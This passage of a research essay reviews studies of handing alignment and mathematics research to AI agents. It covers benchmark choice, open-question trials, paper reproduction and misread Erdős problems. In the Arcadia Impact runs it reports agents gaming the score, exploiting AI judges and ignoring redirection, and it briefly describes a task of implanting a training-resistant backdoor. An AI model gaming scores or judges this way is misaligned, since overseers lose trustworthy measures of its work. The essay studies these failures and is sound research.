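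The poor result of optimizing one benchmark is the evidence for the second reading, but it doesn't show that choosing good benchmarks takes deep understanding. Chen and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmark would lead to methods that generalize, so they recommend using as many as possible, which a newcomer could do. Designing the benchmarks was harder, and other researchers had done most of that work over several years. That earlier work is also why Chen and colleagues call these failures well characterized. A newly discovered failure has no such set of benchmarks, and agents would have nothing to optimize until someone built one.

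Chen and colleagues say their problems are comparatively safe to hand over because they aren't the fuzzy, hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues. In the blog version, Chen and colleagues wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human", decides whether a fix works. The paper's wording, "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations", is more accurate because people specified them, and an error in that choice would affect every later result.

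frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly expects agents to take over problems with an easily verified number while people decide which numbers are worth raising. That boundary may move too. Leike reports in *Alignment Is Not Solved* that Claude took over most of the reading of transcripts during 2025, and reading a model's responses is how Chen and colleagues checked that their benchmarks measured the right behavior. To find out whether agents can choose measures well, researchers could give them only a description of a failure. Some agents would pick or build their own benchmarks, others would receive a set chosen by experts, and a separate audit would show whose methods made models safer.

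### Runs in which the score missed the point

Later runs offer some early evidence on what happens when the measure is poor. Arcadia Impact's *Automated Alignment Runs Are Hard to Study* (2026) describes three tasks that the organization gave to teams of four to six Claude agents. Each run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions.

In the most successful run, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior, known as a backdoor, that would survive further training. They reached the top of the scale almost at once, so they could no longer use the score to measure improvement. They then devised harder tests and used these to find a method that worked. When the team repeated the run, the agents did much the same. In this case, the agents supplied some of the judgment that the proposers had failed to build into the score, though the task was clear enough that they could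 tell what a harder test would look like.

In another run, agents taught a model sets of invented concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge, who knew the task well, reported that all the agents had stayed focused. The team then looked at its "check-ins", in which it copies an agent's conversation during a run and asks the copy what its goal is and whether it would act differently without a competition. A second model rates how closely the copy's answers and the agent's behavior match what the researcher wanted. The check-ins showed that some agents had spent part of their time pursuing the score for its own sake. An agent could lie in a check-in, but check-ins are one of the few direct ways to test whether an agent has misread its goal. A mentor could ask a human executor much the same questions.

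The worst run had the vaguest task, which was to gather evidence and write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers were adopting Claude's opinions. AI judges scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the text had hardly changed because the agents had turned to exploiting the judges. Comments asking them to try something new had little effect, since their original instructions were to maximize the score. Arcadia Impact also suspects that telling the agents in advance what to conclude may have encouraged this behavior.

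The researcher finally gave the agents an independently written version of the post, hoping they would build on it. The agents submitted it, saw that it didn't score highly, and went back to what they had been doing. If the researcher had scored even a rough draft of their own before the run, that would probably have exposed the problem with the judges.

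## AI agents given an open question or an incomplete paper

When a brief includes a score, an AI agent learns something from every attempt. An open research question gives it nothing to maximize, so the agent has to decide which experiments would answer the question and when the answer is good enough. A published paper describes a method that worked but leaves out many of the choices behind it. In 2026, researchers tested agents on both open questions and incomplete papers. Other researchers gave agents mathematics problems and found that a correct proof can still miss what the person who posed the problem had in mind.

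### Six days on someone else's question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found researchers who had finished a paper but not yet published it. They gave an agent the paper's central question and asked those researchers to review what the agent wrote. In this setup, which they call a *shadow evaluation*, the agent can't look up the answer, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

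They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One, from UK AISI, was about whether a language model's personality can be split into separate traits and controlled by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The other, led by Viet Nguyen at the University of Toronto, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models become less accurate when new data differ from the examples they started with, and people may not find out until much later. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy has dropped, but not when the data have changed harmlessly.

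Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, extra computing power for experiments, and web access. The authors wrote the questions and some background, without hinting at which approach was promising. They graded the agents' papers from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The personality paper got a 2 and the alarm paper got a 1.

Much of the work went well. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken computing environments, although 9 of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Both reviewers were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and said the agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a paper look better.

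The agents' problems began after their first results. The personality agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours. The alarm agent tried six approaches, mostly on small or artificial datasets, and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent the rest of its time on a paper arguing that no alarm of the kind requested could work. Nguyen called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". The agents needed more patience before accepting a failure, similar to what the Glasgow physicists learned from Checkhov, who taught them to keep adjusting their apparatus for days before they believed a reading.

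A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts without seeing the rest of the work, and it never recommended acceptance. In its final reviews, the reviewer identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers considered most serious, such as hand-picked traits and a sweeping conclusion from a few tests, but it listed them among many minor complaints. The agents gave all the complaints similar weight. They usually responded by adding a caveat or narrowing a claim, and both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had been told what was wrong but didn't recognize which criticisms called for a fresh start.

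### What the two briefs left out

Some of the failure may have come from the briefs. David Africa, who co-wrote the original personality paper, commented on the draft review that the agent's version "basically misses the point of our paper". He and his co-authors wanted a map of personalities that developers could search when training future models, and a way to discover traits without choosing them in advance. The brief included neither goal. Its requirements were a method of changing behavior through the weights, evidence on whether the traits were independent, and a test on some behavior the agent hadn't trained for. The agent attempted all three, so the brief was at least part of the reason it misread the goal.

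The alarm brief was more explicit, requiring an approach that depended on something special about these models and wouldn't work as well on other kinds. But the agent recommended an alarm that uses only a model's predictions, which would work on almost any model. According to Nguyen's review, the alarm's AUROC was 0.76 on artificially altered data and only 0.60 on real changes. Stating the goal more clearly would probably not have helped, since the brief already included the requirement.

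The agent had looked for warning signs inside the model, but Nguyen wrote in the review that these signals don't work, based on personal experience. Knowing this might have helped the agent. In an ordinary handoff, a proposer could have mentioned it on the first day, and would probably also have checked the agent's progress on the second day and told it not to give up. The experiment therefore shows what agents do with a brief and no further contact, which are harder conditions than those of most fellowships.

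Kirgis and colleagues point out other limits. They studied only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. A software fault restarted the alarm agent 14 times and the personality agent five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory. The low grades are still hard to attribute to bias alone, since the AI reviewers raised many of the same objections.

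The study's main gap as evidence about handoffs is that it did not give the same questions to human outsiders. A capable doctoral student with six days and a one-page brief might also have earned a 2. The study shows that agents fell far short of the proposers' standard, but not how much of the shortfall came from the handoff. A repeat could give half of the agents the original brief and the other half a version that explained the purpose and listed known dead ends. If the second group did much better, the missing context would be to blame, but if both groups again gave up after a few weak tests, the problem would be the agents' judgment.

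### Choices that papers don't mention

An executor working from a published paper at least knows the method worked for somebody. But authors write for colleagues who already know a great deal. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 machine-learning papers with experts' lists of what someone would need to reproduce them. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of the 8,921 requirements. About a quarter of the gaps were missing settings, such as how large an adjustment a model makes at each training step.

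In *What Papers Don't Tell You*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an agent to recover such choices without contacting a paper's authors. They classify each missing choice by the resources the agent needs to recover it, and name the classes with Collins's three terms. The table shows how their use of the terms differs from his.

| Term | What Li and colleagues' agent needs | Their example | What Collins meant |
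|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The cited papers and their code | Which parts of an earlier program the authors reused | Things people could say but don't |
| Somatic | The results of running its own code | Whether the training logs suggest a mistake | Abilities that depend on human bodies and brains |
| Collective | Code and results from many related papers | The usual way of preparing the data | Knowledge that people acquire by belonging to a group |

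In Collins's terms, most of these examples are relational. An author could state the usual way of preparing the data in a sentence. Li and colleagues' agent wrote its "collective" knowledge down as rules, and the rules also helped other language models. Liu and colleagues likewise call missing settings tacit, though anyone who knows a setting can state it. Li and colleagues' definition covers only choices that the agent can eventually recover. It excludes a sense of when to distrust a result if no amount of code would reveal that sense. Because the definition depends on the agent, a more capable model could turn "collective" knowledge into "relational" knowledge without anyone explaining anything.

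The definition is still useful for handoffs because it shows which omissions an executor can fill in on her own. Li and colleagues tested their agent on 40 recent papers. They measured the gap between the scores of the original authors' code and the agent's code as a fraction of the larger score. If the original code scores 0.80 and the agent's scores 0.72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%.

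Li and colleagues' agent had an average gap of 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best existing system and about 80% for a simple agent. All three used Claude Opus 4.5, so the improvement came from what the agents could consult and how they used it, not from a better model. Running the code and correcting it mattered most. Without that step, the gap rose to about 50% in the two fields where they tested this. Without lessons from related papers, it rose to 37% in one field and 39% in the other. An executor can therefore recover a great deal of lost context if she has related code and can test her guesses.

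However, the agent corrected its code partly by comparing its results with those in the paper, and it stopped once they were close enough, so some of its choices may differ from the authors' even where the scores match. Experts who read the code gave it an average of 8.5 out of 10 for completeness and how well it matched the paper, compared with 6.2 for the best existing system, so most of it was probably faithful. An open alignment problem has no published result to compare with.

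### Twelve routes to one number

In *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce a 2022 paper about old stars near the center of the Milky Way. Every run found that the stars were concentrated toward the center, as the paper reported, but the agents couldn't reproduce its figure of about 2.7 kiloparsecs (nearly 9,000 light-years) for how widely the stars were spread.

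The paper's description of its method left three choices open: how to select the stars (three reasonable ways), how to treat the region near the plane of the galaxy (two ways), and whether to correct a small known error in the satellite measurements that give the stars' distances. Wang and colleagues ran all 12 combinations. The results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and one was about 2.7.

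The match with 2.7 is weak evidence that the original astronomers made those three choices. Twelve results spread over that range are only about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart on average, so one of them would probably fall close to 2.7 by chance. Wang and colleagues also warn that matching a published number doesn't show that an agent has reconstructed the reasoning behind it.

The correction, +0.02 thousandths of an arcsecond, mattered a great deal. The agents had read its value in the paper but didn't realize that it applied to the later calculation until the 12 results showed its effect. Naur's second compiler team had similarly overlooked features that its documentation discussed at length. One sentence connecting the correction to the calculation would have been enough for the agents. An experienced astronomer would probably have made the connection unaided, which may be why nobody wrote that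 sentence.

Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers from *Nature* and concluded that 11 left open at least one choice that an agent would need to make. These gaps don't mean that the papers' conclusions are wrong, and the count doesn't show how many gaps would change a result as much as the missing correction did. Classifying the gaps took some interpretation, although a human expert reviewed every item.

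### Passing on failed attempts

Agrawal suggested that companies benefit from an inventor's help partly because inventors remember experiments that failed. To pass on this knowledge, Liu and colleagues propose replacing the paper with a package of files that contains the reasoning, the code with all its settings, the raw results, and a record of everything the researchers tried, including why they abandoned each dead end. Many researchers now work by giving instructions to an AI agent, so a program could compile this record from their conversations with the agent, without anyone having to write a report.

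In a test on 15 papers, agents with such a package completed 64.4% of the reproduction work, weighted by difficulty, while agents with the paper and its original code completed 57.4%. The advantage was larger on hard tasks. But the comparison favors the packages, because Liu and colleagues built them partly from the experts' lists of requirements, and a judge then graded the results against requirements of the same kind. Authors who compiled a package from their own records wouldn't have those lists.

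A second test looked at the failures, using five scored machine-learning tasks. One agent received a polished account of a known solution. Another received the same solution and a record of what earlier agents had tried. Liu and colleagues removed every recorded attempt that had beaten the known solution, so that the second agent couldn't copy a better one.

The agent with the record made a useful start sooner than the agent without it on all five tasks. On one, it began working on a productive idea after nine minutes, while the other took more than six hours to reach the same one. On another, the agent without the record tried an approach the record listed as a dead end, gave up, and tried it again more than five hours later.

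The early lead didn't always last. The agent with the record finished ahead on three tasks and behind on two. On one of those two, it stuck with a design the record recommended, while the other agent thought of compressing the input, which the record didn't mention. Both agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Liu and colleagues used the older, weaker Sonnet 4.5 to repeat the two tasks that the agent with the record had lost, it won both.

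With so few runs, chance could explain some of these reversals, but they fit other evidence. Wen and colleagues' agents progressed more slowly with a long list of specific ideas, and entrants to the Alignment Research Center's contest learned the proposers' assumptions along with the problem. A record of failures seems to help most when it contains information the executor wouldn't have worked out alone.

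Liu and colleagues suggest labeling each failure with the model that produced it, because a better model might succeed where an older one failed. A human proposer could similarly write that she tried an idea for two days on a small model in 2024, so that the executor can judge whether it deserves another attempt. An executor who is told only that the idea doesn't work will probably never try it.

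### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) found in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that agreement on proofs, which Carlsmith counted in favor of delegation, isn't enough to make mathematics easy to hand over. In December 2025, they gave Aletheia, a research agent built by Google DeepMind, 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open on Thomas Bloom's website. Aletheia's own checks left 212 possible solutions, and human mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of them.

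| Verdict | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |

Of the 63 correct solutions, 50 therefore answered a question that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. In most of these cases, Aletheia had read a technical term in a legitimate but unintended sense. "Convolution", for example, can refer to two different operations. Bloom's website explains which conventions it uses, but nobody had given Aletheia the explanation. The agent misread the goal because it lacked this context, which the proposers could have supplied by copying a page of text.

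Other problems contained mistakes, sometimes because the website had miscopied them or left out a condition. The website had copied problem 75 accurately from Erdős's paper, but Erdős had misstated the problem there. Aletheia solved the printed version, which wasn't trivial, and Feng and colleagues learned only from outside experts that Erdős had intended something else. Passing on the written problem perfectly would have produced the same result.

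A misreading often made the problem trivial. A solution of only a few lines isn't a reliable sign of a misreading, though it would probably make a mathematician suspect one, because a supposedly open problem can be easy even when it is read correctly. Nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia solved as intended already had a solution in the literature, and Feng and colleagues think the right expert could have solved almost any of the 13 easily. The slowest part of the project was finding out whether each solution was already known and whether it answered the intended question.

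Even after the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, someone still has to compare the formal statement it proves with the original question. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, likewise warns that proving a formalized or weakened version of a conjecture doesn't by itself settle the intended one. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model produced results on ten open problems in August 2026, all with Lean certificates. With the certificates, readers don't have to check the proofs themselves and have more time to check the statements.

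Proposers can make misreadings less likely. The *Formal Conjectures* (2026) collection includes easier problems, some with known answers, alongside open ones. If an AI system disproves a result mathematicians know to be true, one of the definitions is probably wrong. Choosing suitable problems also helps. The conjectures in *OEIS Open* (2026) are about sequences of whole numbers and are relatively hard to misstate because they generally involve only simple operations.

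*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem stated so vaguely on Bloom's website that nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Kevin Barreto, a mathematician at Cambridge, used GPT-5.2 Pro to settle one version. Participants in the website's forum then worked out, after a short discussion, which version was intended. Barreto asked the model whether its argument could be extended to that version, and it could.

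Some proposers have received the answers they wanted from AI systems that had only text to work from. In *Bolzano*, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) used AI to extract about 3,800 open problems from mathematics and computer science papers, with the definitions and assumptions needed to understand each one. A second AI system then tried to solve them. When it seemed to succeed, the team compared its answer with the original paper rather than the extracted version. They estimate that it solved about 214 problems. They also found proofs that lacked an assumption or addressed a weaker question, but don't report how many.

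The team's strongest evidence comes from 420 problems taken from papers at a leading computer science conference. The team sent four solutions to the researchers who had posed the problems, and they confirmed all four, though they checked only the main idea in two. For these four problems, the handoff apparently lost nothing important. But the team had selected them from 41 promising results, and theorists usually state their open problems far more precisely than anyone can define a deceptive model.

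Solving many problems doesn't mean solving the ones that mathematicians care about most. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open in August 2026 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom's selection was itself a form of problem framing, which a list of every open problem lacks.

### Losses that shrink as models improve

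Better models seem to have reduced the loss of practical detail more than other losses. Kirgis and colleagues report that agents can now reproduce published research far better than they could two years ago, and their own agents solved nearly every engineering problem they encountered. Liu and colleagues' comparison of Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 suggests that a stronger model depends less on a record of earlier attempts, at least for some tasks.

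It is less clear that better models misread fewer goals. A model can't tell from the word "convolution" alone which meaning Erdős had in mind. A more capable model may be more likely to notice the ambiguity, look up the convention or ask, but it may also be better at proving the wrong statement. None of the mathematics studies tested several generations of models on the same ambiguous problems, so they can't show which effect is larger.

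The evidence on judgment is mixed and already somewhat old. Kirgis and colleagues' agents read less of the literature and wrote worse papers in trial runs without extended reasoning, but even with it they gave up on ideas too early. GPT-5.6 Sol, running on OpenAI's own software, made many of the same mistakes on the alarm question. It did find a real dataset to test its ideas on, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying one hypothesis after another.

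Kirgis and colleagues showed a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, the logs of the trial runs and asked it to improve the agents' instructions. It made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is close to the fault it was supposed to correct. They couldn't test Fable 5 as a researcher because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research. They plan to repeat the study with more papers and with GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. Each repeat will need new unpublished papers, because the original personality paper is now public and an agent could look up the answer.
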